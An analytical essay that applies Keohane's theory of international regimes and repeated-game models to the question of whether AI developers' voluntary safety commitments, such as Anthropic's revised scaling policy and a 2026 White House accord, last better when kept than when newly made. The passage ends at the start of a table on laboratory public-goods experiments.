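# Keeping existing AI safety commitments versus making new ones: which cooperation lasts longer

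## What it means to keep a safety commitment and to make a new one

An AI safety commitment is a public promise by a company that develops AI systems to do or not do something for the sake of safety. A developer may promise to test a model for dangerous abilities before release, to protect the model's files from theft, or to stop training when it cannot make the next model safe. Since 2023 the large developers have made many such promises, mostly without being legally required to, and have rewritten some and dropped others. Does cooperation on safety last longer when companies keep their existing commitments or when they make new ones? In *After Hegemony* (1984), the political scientist Robert Keohane argued that international arrangements between governments are easier to maintain than to create. AI companies are not governments, so it is unclear whether his claim applies to them.

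Counting kept and new safety commitments is not very useful without a way to tell a kept promise from a changed one, or a new promise from an old one reworded. Two events of 2026 illustrate the difficulty. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, adopted a Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. According to Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, perhaps the policy's most notable part was a promise to pause the scaling of its models, or delay their deployment, whenever its ability to build them exceeded its ability to follow its own safety procedures. In February 2026 Anthropic removed the unconditional form of that promise. Then on 29 September President Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight, as Mascellino reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence'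 Safety Accord* (2026).

### The terms

The two main forms of commitment are joint pledges, which several companies sign together, and safety policies, which individual developers publish and can revise on their own. A safety policy sets out which model capabilities trigger which safeguards. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, found that twelve companies had published a safety policy.

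The main commitments since 2023 are the White House voluntary commitments (July 2023), Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (September 2023), OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (December 2023), Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (May 2024), the Seoul summit's Frontier AI Safety Commitments (May 2024), version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy (February 2026), Anthropic's promise to admit outside evaluators (September 2026), and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (September 2026).

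Keohane's claim concerned regimes. Krasner (1982), in *Structural Causes and Regime Consequences*, defined a regime as a set of principles, norms, rules and procedures around which actors' expectations converge in one area, and most scholars in the field start from this definition. He distinguished regimes from one-off agreements that shift with every change in power or interest. His example, taken from Robert Jervis, was the restraint both sides showed in the Korean War. Jervis did not count it as a regime because each side held back for its own short-term reasons.

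There is some evidence that AI developers have a regime in this sense. METR found that nine of the twelve policies set capability thresholds, nine gave conditions for halting deployment and eight gave conditions for halting development. But similar documents are weaker evidence of a regime than similar expectations would be, because a company can copy a rival's wording without expecting the rival to act on it.

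Four more terms describe what can happen to a rule:

- **Creation** brings a rule into force among parties whom it did not bind before.
- **Maintenance** is continued compliance with a rule already in force, and it includes the effort to keep others complying.
- **Revision** changes the content of a rule while the document or institution that carries it continues.
- **Replacement** lets one rule lapse and puts another in its place for the same purpose.

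Keohane's thesis depends on his claim that a regime may survive in conditions that would not have been good enough to create it. The general term for this is hysteresis. For example, a hot log fire will burn wood that is too damp to start one.

### Hard cases

Anthropic has rewritten its policy several times under the same name, and the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) lists nine versions. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. Version 3.4 separates Anthropic's own plans from a more ambitious set of recommendations for the whole industry, which the company declines to commit to unilaterally. Anthropic does promise to delay a highly capable model until it can make a strong safety case, if it has clear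 evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, and only while it believes that its lead is significant. That last condition is an escape clause, which releases a party from its promise in stated circumstances.

Krasner distinguishes changes within a regime, which alter its rules and procedures, from changes of the regime itself, which alter its principles and norms. Anthropic's old principle was to keep the risk from its own models acceptable whatever its rivals did. Its new principle makes the strictest measures depend on what rivals do. By Krasner's test, Anthropic therefore replaced the pause rule, although it revised the document as a whole.

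Other rules in the same document survived. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, traces the promise to appoint a Responsible Scaling Officer to the first version, and version 3.4 still contains it. It therefore makes sense to count each rule separately.

Anthropic (2026) wrote that it had always planned the policy as a living document, and in the first version it did describe "iterative commitments", meaning that it would define the higher safety levels later. As a defence against the charge that Anthropic broke its word, this covers additions to an unfinished scheme better than it covers the removal of a consequence the company had already written down. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (thezvi) reports that many outsiders who follow the matter closely regard the change as a broken commitment. Krasner thought such judgements were never easy, because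 behaviour alone does not settle them. When industrial countries granted poorer ones special terms of trade in the 1970s, the rich countries saw a temporary exception within the old regime, while speakers for the Third World saw a new principle.

Another difficulty arises when a pledge outlasts its sponsor. The Biden administration collected the White House commitments in July 2023, and Biden left office in January 2025. The promises had no legal force that could expire with his term, and the text still exists. But maintaining a commitment includes working to keep others complying, and a new administration now held the office that had collected the promises. Companies maintain such a pledge if they keep acting on it and expect each other to do the same. If they slowly stop and nobody announces a new rule, the result is what Krasner calls weakening, in which practice drifts away from unchanged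 rules.

A new pledge can also repeat old ones, as much of the 2026 accord does. Under the accord, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, each company monitors its models during training and deployment, empowers an internal team to check the controls, works with an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and sets up an independent board committee. The year before, METR had found provisions on oversight in all twelve safety policies. Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that his company had already committed unilaterally to admitting embedded evaluators, who are outsiders with access like an employee's.

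The accord's clause on outside evaluators mostly restates a promise Anthropic had already made, but it is a new commitment for signatories that had never promised this. Counting the whole accord as a single new commitment therefore overstates how much the companies added by signing. Restating the promise may still matter, because a company that once made it alone has now made it alongside its rivals.

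### What counts as lasting

A commitment can last in three ways that people often confuse. Formal survival means the text or organisation still exists, even if no one acts on it. Unchanged content means the rule still requires what it did when the parties adopted it. Compliance means the parties do what the rule requires.

Suppose a developer promises in 2024 to publish its safety tests before each release. In 2025 it changes the wording to "within a reasonable time". In 2026 it releases two models and never publishes tests for either. The policy is still on the company's website, so the commitment formally survives, but it no longer sets a deadline, and the company does not comply even with the weaker wording. A survey of which policies still exist would count this one as a success.

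A perfect record of compliance with a policy's current text means little if nobody checks that text against the original, since a developer can always comply with a rule that it has loosened enough. In the post announcing version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic wrote that it could have defined the safeguards for its higher safety levels to make compliance easy, but that it chose not to because this would have undermined the policy's spirit.

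Conditional promises are harder still to score. Anthropic built its 2023 policy on if-then commitments, under which the company would introduce stricter safeguards if a model passed a certain level of capability. It activated a stricter set in May 2025, so that part of the policy has been tested. The policy also included a promise to pause, but in version 3.4 Anthropic says the situation in which one developer pauses while the others continue has not yet arisen. If so, the most expensive part of the 2023 policy lapsed without anyone learning whether the company would have honoured it.

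A company can also do more than it has promised. In late November 2026 Anthropic announced that it had delayed training its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to strengthen security and alignment work, as Mathur reported in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January, moves 100 staff to safety work*. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. It looks much like what the company's 2023 pause rule was for, but Anthropic had given up that rule nine months earlier. The company was therefore not complying with the rule, and nothing obliges it to do the same next time. Still, the delay is a reason not to infer a company's behaviour from its written commitments alone, whether those commitments are strong or weak.

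### The incentive to break a promise

Keohane distinguished cooperation from harmony. In harmony, each party already serves the others' interests by pursuing its own, so nobody needs to promise anything. Cooperation requires the parties to adjust their behaviour to one another. A safety commitment that a developer can keep without giving anything up therefore provides very little evidence about durability. Better evidence comes from cases where the developer would gain by breaking its word.

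The usual model of such a case is the prisoner's dilemma. In this example, two developers, A and B, have each promised to hold back a new AI model until it passes certain safety tests. Each decides whether to keep the promise without knowing what the other will do. The numbers below are invented, with A's result first and higher numbers better.

| | B keeps the promise | B breaks it |
|---|---|---|
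| **A keeps the promise** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A breaks it** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B keeps the promise, A gets 5 by breaking it and 3 by keeping it. If B breaks it, A gets 1 by breaking it and 0 by keeping it. So A does better by breaking the promise, whatever B does. The same is true for B, so both end up with 1 when they could have had 3. The temptation is the immediate gain from breaking the promise while the other party keeps it, here 5 − 3 = 2. The zero in the table is roughly the outcome Anthropic gave as its reason for dropping the unconditional promise, in which careful developers stop and the ones with the weakest protections set the pace.

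Repeated dealings can give each side a reason to keep its promise. Suppose that after each round A and B meet again with probability *d*, and that each keeps its promise until the other breaks it and never again afterwards. Keeping is then worth 3 a round, or 3/(1 − *d*) in all. Breaking is worth 5 once and 1 a round from then on, or 5 + *d*/(1 − *d*) in all. Keeping is at least as good when *d* is at least 0.5. If the payoff for breaking alone rises from 5 to 9, *d* must be at least 0.75. So a promise that held for years can fail when the commercial stakes rise, even if nobody's character has changed and the wording is the same. Slow detection also raises the threshold. With the original payoffs, it rises from 0.5 to about 0.71 if B needs two rounds to notice a breach.

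Repetition makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it. If each developer expects the other to break its promise every time, breaking every time is still the best reply. Some rivalries also leave nothing to cooperate about. Krasner noted that regimes cannot matter where each side cares only about the difference between its own result and the other's. In the table, that difference is zero whether both keep their promises or both break them, so two developers who cared only about their lead would gain nothing from a mutual promise. How far AI companies think this way is a fairly important empirical question.

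An assurance problem is milder than a prisoner's dilemma. Swapping the 3s and the 5s in the table makes mutual restraint worth 5 to each developer and breaking alone worth 3. A then wants to keep its promise if B does, and its only reason to break it is fear that B will break its own. Assurance is a party's confidence that the others will comply if it does. With these numbers, A should keep its promise if it thinks the chance that B will comply is at least one third. In a prisoner's dilemma played once, A should break its promise however confident it is that B will comply.

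Reputation may be able to turn the first game into the second, and Amodei claims that it does. When recruits join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he tells them to say so to the companies they turned down, and he reports that those companies then take much more interest in the practice. He is describing his own company's strategy and gives no figures. If a developer loses enough staff and customers by breaking a promise, the 5 in the first table can fall below 3.

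Conditional cooperators cooperate if others do and stop if others stop. Anthropic now presents itself as one, having added commitments meant to apply when it can be confident that other relevant developers are following the same recommendations. Taken at face value, this describes an assurance problem, which better information about rivals would do much to solve. But a developer in a true prisoner's dilemma has every reason to make the same statement, because it requires nothing of the developer while rivals remain unverified. The two would behave differently only after rivals had visibly complied, when the conditional cooperator would keep its promise and the other developer would break it as soon as the temptation was large enough.

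## Why agreements should be easier to keep than to make

After the Second World War, the United States took the lead in creating the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the treaty that set the rules for trade. By the 1970s it no longer dominated the world economy as it once had. Many scholars believed that such arrangements need a hegemon, a state strong enough to make and enforce the rules, so they expected the arrangements to fall apart as the United States weakened. Keohane (2016), in *After Hegemony Cooperation is Still Possible*, recalls that his argument was a response to people who thought the end of American hegemony would bring a new era of conflict.

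The trade and monetary regimes weakened in the 1970s, but the organisations at their centre outlived American dominance. Outside the severe recessions of 1975 and 1982–83, the industrial countries' exports kept growing faster than their output. In earlier work with Joseph Nye, Keohane had attributed this persistence to inertia without explaining its source. In *The Demand for International Regimes* (1982), he called that account essentially ad hoc and started to replace it.

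Keohane's *After Hegemony* explains why international regimes are easier to keep than to create. Founding a regime takes a lot of effort, which the members of an existing regime have already made. A working regime also gives its members information about one another, which makes further cooperation less risky. A member that breaks a rule harms its reputation and risks retaliation from the others, perhaps on a different issue. Keohane concludes that conditions can be too poor to create a regime but good enough to keep one, and that unhappy members will usually try to amend a regime before they abandon it.

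He assumes throughout that governments are selfish, because he wanted to show that cooperation could survive even then. He also borrowed several ideas from economists who studied competing firms. Both facts make the argument easier to apply to AI developers, but each of its premises fits them less well than it fits governments.

### What founding costs

In 1960 the economist Ronald Coase argued that people can often settle conflicts by bargaining, without any authority over them. In Keohane's version of Coase's example, soot from a paint factory lands on the washing that a laundry hangs outside. Moving the drying indoors would cost the laundry $20,000, while the factory could install equipment to stop the soot for $10,000. If the law lets the factory pollute, the laundry can pay it $15,000 to install the equipment, which leaves each of them $5,000 better off.

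Coase's result depends on clear legal rights, full information and free negotiation. Governments dealing with one another have none of these, so Keohane inverted the result and expected that many mutually beneficial agreements would never happen. The agreements in his examples needed a push, which came from the United States for the IMF and GATT, and from a sudden crisis for the International Energy Agency, whose members agree to share oil in an emergency.

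Parties that all want an agreement still have to choose which one. Nilssen, in *Strategic Competition*, describes a standard case in which two firms can share a monopoly profit by keeping their prices high. If they are patient enough to sustain the monopoly price, they can also sustain any lower price above cost, so there are infinitely many stable agreements. AI developers could easily have the same difficulty choosing. Two of them might each prefer any shared testing rule to none, while each wants the rule that suits its own models.

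In *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, Fearon (1998) showed why states can take a long time to agree on terms. In his model, states first bargain over a deal and then try to enforce it in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. When the states care a great deal about the future, enforcement is easier because a cheater has more to lose. But caring about the future can also delay the agreement, because states that expect to live with the terms for longer have more reason to hold out for better ones.

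The sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe, whom Keohane quotes, pointed out that past spending may leave behind something useful. A rational actor ignores a sunk cost, which is one that nobody can recover, but still takes into account what the money built. Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer has spent $5 million on building a team that can test each new model for $1 million. A better scheme would cost $0.8 million per model, but it would take another $5 million to set up. The developer would have to test 25 models before the switch paid for itself, so it will probably keep the team it already has. Keohane thinks regimes persist in the same way, even when every member would prefer somewhat different rules.

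This explanation gives little reason to expect a joint pledge that companies announce in a press release to last, however many companies sign it. A few meetings may be enough to produce one, and afterward there may be no staff or procedures that anyone would miss. Keohane himself observed that if regimes took no effort or money to build, there would be little point in building them, because governments could simply make an agreement whenever a problem came up. In his argument, regimes are worth keeping because they are hard to build.

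A developer that intends to follow its own safety policy has to choose capability thresholds, design tests for them and hire people to run the tests. This investment makes it cheaper to test the next model. But it doesn't make a pause cheaper, because a company with an excellent testing team loses just as much revenue by delaying a model as a company without one. So sunk costs should protect the routine parts of a safety policy much better than expensive promises such as a pause. Anthropic's record fits this, since the company kept its Responsible Scaling Officer and dropped its unconditional promise to pause. That is only one case, though, and a simpler explanation is that pausing would have cost far more than employing an officer.

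### Information and the two equilibria

Used-car buyers often can't tell a good car from a bad one, so they offer less than a good car is worth, and honest sellers may refuse to sell. The economist George Akerlof used this example to show how ignorance on one side can prevent trades that would benefit both. Keohane thinks governments have a similar problem with promises. A government that can't tell whether its partner is sincere, or whether its partner will keep its word when circumstances get worse, gives the promise less weight or stays out of the agreement.

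Regimes help by giving governments rules to judge one another against and meetings where they can do so. Officials who work together for years also make friends, and may end up seeing each other's confidential documents. A new regime starts with none of this, but an old one may have so much of it that its members would lose a good deal by leaving, even if the country that founded it no longer has the power to hold it together.

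Keohane supported this with a model of a few rival firms from Williamson's *A Dynamic Theory of Interfirm Behavior* (1965). Williamson assumed that communication and cooperation each increase the other, that firms cooperate more when their cooperation has gone well in the past, and that outside conditions affect how well the group performs. Keohane reports that the model has two equilibria, one with a lot of communication and cooperation and one with little of either. Firms tend to stay in whichever equilibrium they reach.

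An example with invented numbers shows how this produces hysteresis. Suppose the conditions facing an industry are rated from 0 to 10, with higher ratings more favorable to cooperation. Firms that don't trust each other might start cooperating only when conditions reach 7. Once they cooperate, they talk more and see that their cooperation works, so they continue until conditions fall below 3. At 5, firms that were already cooperating would continue, while firms that weren't would not start, so someone would need to know the industry's history as well as its current conditions to predict whether its firms were cooperating.

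Hysteresis can also work against cooperation. If conditions fall to 2 and the firms stop cooperating, a recovery to 5 won't be enough to make them start again. People who cite Keohane in favour of keeping old agreements sometimes overlook this. His argument gives AI developers a reason to protect any cooperation they already have, but it implies that small improvements in conditions will accomplish very little if they aren't cooperating yet.

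Many AI developers publish their safety policies, so it is easy to find out what they have promised. It is harder to find out what they are doing, because rivals can't normally watch each other's training runs or read each other's internal test results. Competition law may also discourage developers from discussing release dates, because regulators worry about the kind of communication that Williamson described.

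More talk wouldn't necessarily help. Keohane quotes Susan Strange, a critic of the idea of regimes, who observed that governments in the 1970s spoke mildly in trade organisations while acting harshly. He agreed that diplomats learn to convey only what they want to convey, and that governments need to know their partners, not merely know about them. He also argued that a secretive government has more trouble persuading others of its good faith than an open one whose documents leak. If the same is true of companies, a developer that protects its secrets very well makes its safety promises less believable, even when they are sincere.

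Another problem with published information is that a developer can read it without belonging to any agreement. A company that withdrew its safety policy tomorrow could still download everyone else's policies and test results. In Keohane's account, members value a regime partly because it provides information they couldn't easily get outside it. Publishing everything helps outsiders check on developers, but it gives no developer a reason to stay.

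A defender of Keohane could reply that AI developers also have private channels. Staff move between companies and know people at their former employers, rather like the officials who see each other's documents. Anthropic's promise to admit embedded evaluators could add a more formal channel if other companies keep similar promises. Evaluators could tell each developer whether its rivals were complying, on condition that the developer admitted evaluators too. A company that withdrew would stop learning whether the others were complying. This would be close to what Keohane had in mind, but a promise to admit evaluators does not by itself commit anyone to share findings with rivals on those terms.

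### Reputation and retaliation

Keohane uses a trade example to explain why governments often obey rules that go against what he calls their myopic self-interest, meaning their interest in one issue considered by itself. In the example, manufacturers of nuts and bolts ask their government to limit imports. The government would agree if it considered only nuts and bolts. But it also wants other countries to buy its semiconductors, and breaking the GATT rules on nuts and bolts would make that harder to negotiate, so it refuses.

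Keohane adds that deception becomes less of a problem as a regime covers more issues and each issue becomes a smaller part of the whole. A government that cheats on one of fifty issues gains a little and risks cooperation on the other forty-nine. AI developers, by contrast, have few issues to settle with one another, and one of them, how fast to build and release more capable models, may be worth more than all the rest together.

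AI companies also have fewer ways to retaliate than countries do. A country can raise tariffs on another country's goods, but rival AI companies mostly sell to the same customers, so they have less to withhold from one another. The most obvious response to a developer that breaks a promise is to break the same promise. This is a fairly weak deterrent, because the first developer may have expected its rivals to break it anyway, and some of them may welcome the excuse.

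Keohane acknowledges that governments have also found retaliation difficult. When he wrote, GATT members had used the treaty's retaliation provisions only once, and it hadn't worked. Punishing a cheater hurts the country that does it, while every other member benefits. He doesn't think fear of setting a bad example deters much cheating either, since a selfish government will count only the damage to itself. He relies more on reputation, because the harm from a bad reputation falls entirely on the government that broke its word, and other governments will be less willing to make agreements with it afterwards.

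Reputation gives nobody a reason to obey a rule when violations are secret or when others can no longer respond to them, a point for which Keohane cites the legal scholar Philip Heymann. A developer could break a promise about what it does inside the company, such as how thoroughly it tests a model that only its employees use, and outsiders might not find out for a long time.

The value of a good reputation also depends on what its owner plans to use it for. The governments Keohane describes want to keep making agreements for decades, but a developer that expects one company to take a permanent lead within a few years has much less use for a reputation as a good partner. However, AI companies also care what people other than their rivals think of them. Amodei claims that recruits care about safety practices and that this changes how competing employers behave. Customers and governments may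 care too, and a government that both buys and regulates AI systems can make other things a developer wants depend on whether it keeps its promises. Reputation therefore seems the most promising of Keohane's mechanisms for AI commitments, although it works mainly through outsiders, whereas in his account the members of a regime judge one another.

Even then, reputation may protect agreements less than it appears to. American officials in the 1970s and early 1980s often protected domestic manufacturers by getting foreign producers to accept "voluntary" limits on their exports. Import quotas would have been simpler to impose and kept more of the money at home, but the voluntary limits avoided a direct violation of GATT. Keohane takes this as a sign that governments still cared about the rules, though it also suggests they had found a way around them. AI developers have an easier way, because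 a company that no longer wants to follow its safety policy can rewrite it. If critics punish open revision less than secret violation, concern for reputation will keep developers honest about which rules they follow without making them keep any particular rule.

### Amending instead of abandoning

Keohane expected regimes "to evolve rather than to die". Governments join a regime without knowing what it will eventually ask of them, and some will come to dislike parts of it. If founding a replacement would be difficult and might fail, they are better off repairing the regime they have. This should make an existing commitment more durable, since its members can adapt it when circumstances change without losing everything they have built.

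Durability is harder to judge when an organisation outlives the rules agreed alongside it. On 15 August 1971 the United States unilaterally broke the monetary rules that governments had agreed at Bretton Woods in 1944, but the IMF, which those governments had created at the same time, survived. Counts of defunct international organisations leave out this kind of failure because they measure only formal survival.

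A government that wants to change a treaty normally has to persuade the other members, and their power to refuse protects the content of the rules. An AI developer, by contrast, can revise its own safety policy without asking its rivals. Keohane argues that amending an agreement is attractive because it takes less effort than starting again. For a single developer both are easy, since it could withdraw a policy and publish a different one under a new name with about the same effort as releasing the next version. The name of a policy may therefore last for many years without providing much evidence that its rules were hard to give up.

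Keeping one document under the same name has some value. When a developer publishes the document's old versions with a list of changes, as Anthropic does, critics can compare them and ask why a rule has disappeared. This would be harder if each rule had come from a separate announcement. Whether the comparison restrains the developer depends on how much it cares about its reputation with those critics.

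### The realist objection

A more basic objection is that focusing on rules overlooks what sustains them. Krasner describes a wide disagreement among scholars of regimes. Some, such as Oran Young, thought that no pattern of behaviour could last long without producing a corresponding regime. Strange thought that talk of regimes obscured economic and power relationships, and Krasner believed that most scholars of international relations probably shared her view.

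In *The False Promise of International Institutions*, Mearsheimer (1994) argues that international institutions reflect the self-interest of the great powers and have no independent effect on how states behave. He is a realist, meaning that he explains what states do by their power and their need for security in a world without a government above them. If he is right, a rule lasts for as long as the powerful want it to, regardless of its age. Old rules would still tend to survive from one year to the next, because the interests that produced them usually survive too. An observer might then conclude that rules are easy to maintain, even though they lasted only because the interests behind them were stable.

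In AI, the powerful actors are the leading developers and the governments that can help or obstruct them. A realist would expect a safety commitment to hold while it burdens the leaders little or burdens their rivals more, and to fail once that changed, regardless of how much had been invested in it. When developers say they revised a rule because of competition, a realist will take that as confirmation of the theory.

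Keohane and Martin (1995), in *The Promise of Institutionalist Theory*, replied by looking at Mearsheimer's earlier forecasts. In 1990 he had suggested that NATO might disintegrate without a Soviet threat and that the European Community would probably grow weaker. Five years later neither was in decline. The European Community, by then the European Union, had just admitted new members, and NATO was preparing to do the same. They also asked why governments spend so much money and effort on institutions if they have no effect. They argued that whether an institution exists still matters when power and interests are held constant, but did not claim that institutions can overcome any distribution of power.

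This is a good reply to the claim that institutions have no effect, but it doesn't show how large the effect is. Five years is not long for a military alliance, and a realist could say that the United States still had its own reasons for wanting NATO. Better evidence would be a case in which the interests of the powerful changed but the rule lasted, without anyone redesigning it to suit them. Such a case would help decide between Keohane, who expects a delay between the change in interests and the end of the rule, and Mearsheimer, who has no particular reason to expect one.

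Another of the realists' points seems to apply especially to AI. It is the danger of what the political scientist Charles Lipson called "swift, decisive defection". A country that loses money because a trading partner cheated can respond next year, but Mearsheimer notes that a country betrayed on a military matter might be destroyed first. Answering cooperation with cooperation and cheating with cheating works only if the victim survives the first betrayal. A developer that believes a lead of a few months in AI could become permanent will feel that it faces the military kind of risk, even if only market share is at stake.

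The other point concerns relative gains, meaning who gains more from an agreement. Mearsheimer argues that states care about this partly because wealth pays for armies and partly because governments want their own firms to beat foreign ones. Keohane and Martin accept that this happens but say it depends on circumstances. They cite Duncan Snidal, who showed that relative gains should have little influence on cooperation when the total benefits are large or when more than two states take part. A developer that gives up ground to one rival to stay ahead of another may have gained nothing. Snidal's result is somewhat encouraging for AI, which has several leading developers, but less so for anyone who sees AI as a contest between two countries.

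Companies can also disagree about who will be stronger later. Tingley examines bargaining in which one side expects to gain strength and can't credibly promise not to take advantage of it. The other side may then prefer a damaging conflict now, and it has more reason to if it cares more about the future. A long future therefore makes an agreement harder to keep in such a case. In AI, a developer that expects its systems to speed up its own research might promise to respect a pact among equals, but its rivals would have good reason to doubt that it would still want the pact once it was far ahead.

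### A worked example

The model below is an illustration with invented numbers, and none of the writers above proposed it. It compares a developer deciding whether to keep an existing rule with one deciding whether to help establish the same rule.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| *b* | Gain to each developer, in each period, when all of them comply | Varies |
| *g* | Temptation, the immediate gain from breaking the rule while the others keep it | 5 |
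| *d* | Discount factor, the value today of one unit in the next period | 0.9 |
| *K* | Cost of founding the rule | 6 |
| *L* | Loss from complying alone for one period | 10 |
| *p* | Chance that the others join | 0.6 |

Under the existing rule, as in the earlier repeated game, one breach ends compliance for good, so a developer that breaks the rule gains *g* at once and loses *b* in every later period. Those losses are worth *d*·*b* + *d*²·*b* + …, or *d*·*b*/(1 − *d*). With *d* = 0.9 and *g* = 5, keeping the rule is at least as good as breaking it when 9*b* ≥ 5, so *b* must be at least about 0.56. People don't follow such conditions exactly, but they do respond to them. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, collected data from many experiments and found that cooperation is more likely to arise when the players' own interests can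 sustain it.

A developer that founds the rule pays *K*, which is 6 here, whether or not the others join. With probability 0.6 they join, and the developer gains *b* in every period from the first, which is worth *b*/(1 − *d*), or 10*b*. With probability 0.4 they don't join, and it loses another 10 before it gives up. Its expected gain is therefore 0.6 × 10*b* − 0.4 × 10 − 6, or 6*b* − 10, so founding the rule is worthwhile only if *b* is at least 1.67.

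A rule with *b* = 1 falls between the two thresholds. If it already exists, each developer would give up 9 to gain 5 by breaking it, so the rule survives. If it doesn't exist, a developer that tried to found it would expect to lose 4. Any rule with *b* between 0.56 and 1.67 would likewise survive if it existed but be a losing bet to found, which illustrates Keohane's claim that agreements are easier to keep than to make.

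The next table shows how the size of this range depends on the costs and risks of founding an agreement. Each row changes only what it lists.

| Case | Keeping needs *b* of at least | Founding needs *b* of at least |
|---|---|---|
| Original numbers | 0.56 | 1.67 |
| Others very likely to join (*p* = 0.9) | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| No founding cost (*K* = 0) | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| Temptation rises (*g* = 15) | 1.67 | 1.67 |

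An existing rule has almost no advantage over a new one if the new one has no founding cost, as with a pledge that is little more than a press release. If a company can also wait to see whether others comply before it acts, then *L* is zero too and signing carries no risk. The company might then sign a pledge for the publicity at *b* = 0.3, although the pledge needs *b* = 0.56 to survive. Such a pledge is easier to make than to keep, which is the opposite of what Keohane claimed for regimes.

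A larger temptation also removes the advantage of an existing rule. If *g* increases from 5 to 15, keeping the rule requires 9*b* ≥ 15, so *b* must be at least 1.67, the same level that founding requires. Above 15, the temptation is the main obstacle in both cases, because a sensible developer won't found a rule that it expects everyone to break. The rule already exists and its founding cost is sunk, but that no longer makes it easier to keep than to found. The rule with *b* = 1 fails as soon as *g* passes 9.

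Even a brief rise in *g* can do lasting damage. Suppose *g* jumps to 15 for one period, perhaps because one developer has a product that nobody else can match yet, and then returns to 5. With *b* = 1, the developer breaks the rule during that period. Conditions are then as good as before, but the developers have to found the rule again, and *b* = 1 isn't enough for that. Even if they can reuse the old text and founding the rule takes no effort, *b* must be at least 1.5 if the episode has reduced *p* from 0.6 to 0.4. An escape clause might have prevented this by letting everyone suspend the rule for one period, though each developer would lose 1.

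Amendment can also sometimes save part of a rule. Suppose *g* has risen permanently to 15, and the developers loosen the rule so that *b* falls from 1 to 0.8 and the temptation to break it falls to 6. The future gains from keeping the looser rule are worth 9 × 0.8 = 7.2, which is more than 6, so the rule holds. Nobody would have set up this looser rule from scratch, so the developers are better off for having had the stricter one. But this works only if the amendment reduces the temptation by much more than it reduces the benefit. If *b* had fallen to 0.3 instead, the future gains would be worth only 2.7, and everyone would break the amended rule even though it formally remained in place.

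So far, the rise in temptation has surprised the developers. If everyone instead knows that the rule will certainly collapse in period 10, then in period 9 there is no future compliance left to protect, and each developer takes the 5 it can gain by breaking the rule. Everyone can foresee this in period 8, so they have no reason to comply then either. The same reasoning applies to every period back to the first. Game theorists call this backward induction, and it implies that an expected breakdown years away can end cooperation today.

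People may not reason so far ahead. Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017) reviewed earlier experiments on prisoner's dilemmas with a known last round and ran a new one. They say the earlier evidence is inconclusive on whether cooperation declines with experience. They also found that payoffs and other features significantly affected how much people initially cooperated, which should not happen if everyone follows backward induction.

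An uncertain date does less damage than a known one. Suppose there is a 10% chance each period that the temptation rises so far that all the developers break the rule together before the next period. They then value each future period at 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81, of the one before. For them to keep the rule, *b* must now be at least 1.17 instead of 0.56, but a sufficiently valuable rule would still survive. The developers might therefore cooperate for longer if they are unsure when competition will become too intense than if they all expect it in the same year.

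All of these results hold *b* fixed or let it fall, which may be the wrong assumption for AI. More capable models are worth more to the company that releases them first, so *g* rises. They may also be more dangerous, in which case every developer gains more from mutual restraint and *b* rises too. If *g* goes from 5 to 15 while *b* goes from 1 to 3, the rule still holds comfortably, because 9 × 3 is 27, well above 15. With these numbers, an existing rule holds as long as *b* stays above one ninth of *g*. Expecting *b* to grow also helps. If the developers expect it to grow by 5% each period, future compliance is worth about 17 times the current *b* instead of 9 times, so the rule can withstand a temptation of 5 even if *b* is only 0.29 today.

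But developers act on what they believe *b* to be, and they disagree about how dangerous their models are. With *g* at 15, a company that thinks *b* is 3 will keep the rule and a company that thinks it is 1 will break it. Evidence that persuaded the second company of the danger would do more to preserve the rule than its age or how difficult it was to found. Both companies would then also believe *b* is above the 1.67 needed to found a rule, so they would have reason to make another if the old one had already failed.

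## Laboratory experiments on maintaining and creating shared goods

In the worked example, an existing rule had an advantage because nobody had to set it up again. People might also keep an existing arrangement simply because it exists, a tendency economists call status quo bias. If this bias applied to cooperation, a group would find it easier to preserve a shared good than to create one. Gächter, Kölle and Quercia (2017), in *Reciprocity and the Tragedies of Maintaining and Providing the Commons*, tested this prediction and found the opposite.

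### One game in two versions

In the maintenance version of their game, four people share a pool of 80 tokens, and each can withdraw up to 20 without knowing what the others will do. A withdrawn token is worth 1 unit of money to the person who takes it, while a token left in the pool is worth 0.4 units to each of the four, or 1.6 units in all. Each person earns 32 units if nobody withdraws anything and 20 if everyone withdraws all 20 tokens they can.

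In the provision version, the pool starts empty. Each person has 20 tokens and chooses how many to put in. If *w* is what a person withdraws and *c* is what a person contributes, that person earns:

- Maintenance: *w* + 0.4 × (80 − everyone's withdrawals)
- Provision: 20 − *c* + 0.4 × everyone's contributions

Leaving a token in the pool has the same effect as contributing one, so replacing *c* with 20 − *w* turns the provision formula into the maintenance formula. Someone who takes 20 tokens while the others take none earns 20 + 0.4 × 60 = 44 units, 12 more than by cooperating, and leaves each of the others with 24. The gain is 12 whatever the others do, and it is the same in both versions. A person who cared only about money and played once would therefore take everything in the maintenance version and contribute nothing in the provision version.

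The researchers recruited 704 students at the University of Nottingham, and each played only one version. Some played a single round, which gave them no strategic reason to cooperate. Others played 27 rounds in groups that changed every round, so they could learn how people generally behaved but couldn't build a relationship with anyone. The rest played 27 rounds in the same group, where cooperating might benefit a player because the others could respond to it. Nobody knew how many rounds there would be, so players couldn't reason backward from the last one.

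The table gives the average number of tokens in the pool after everyone had decided. Its last row comes from another experiment with 172 students, who could also punish one another.

| Design | Maintenance | Provision |
|---|---|---|
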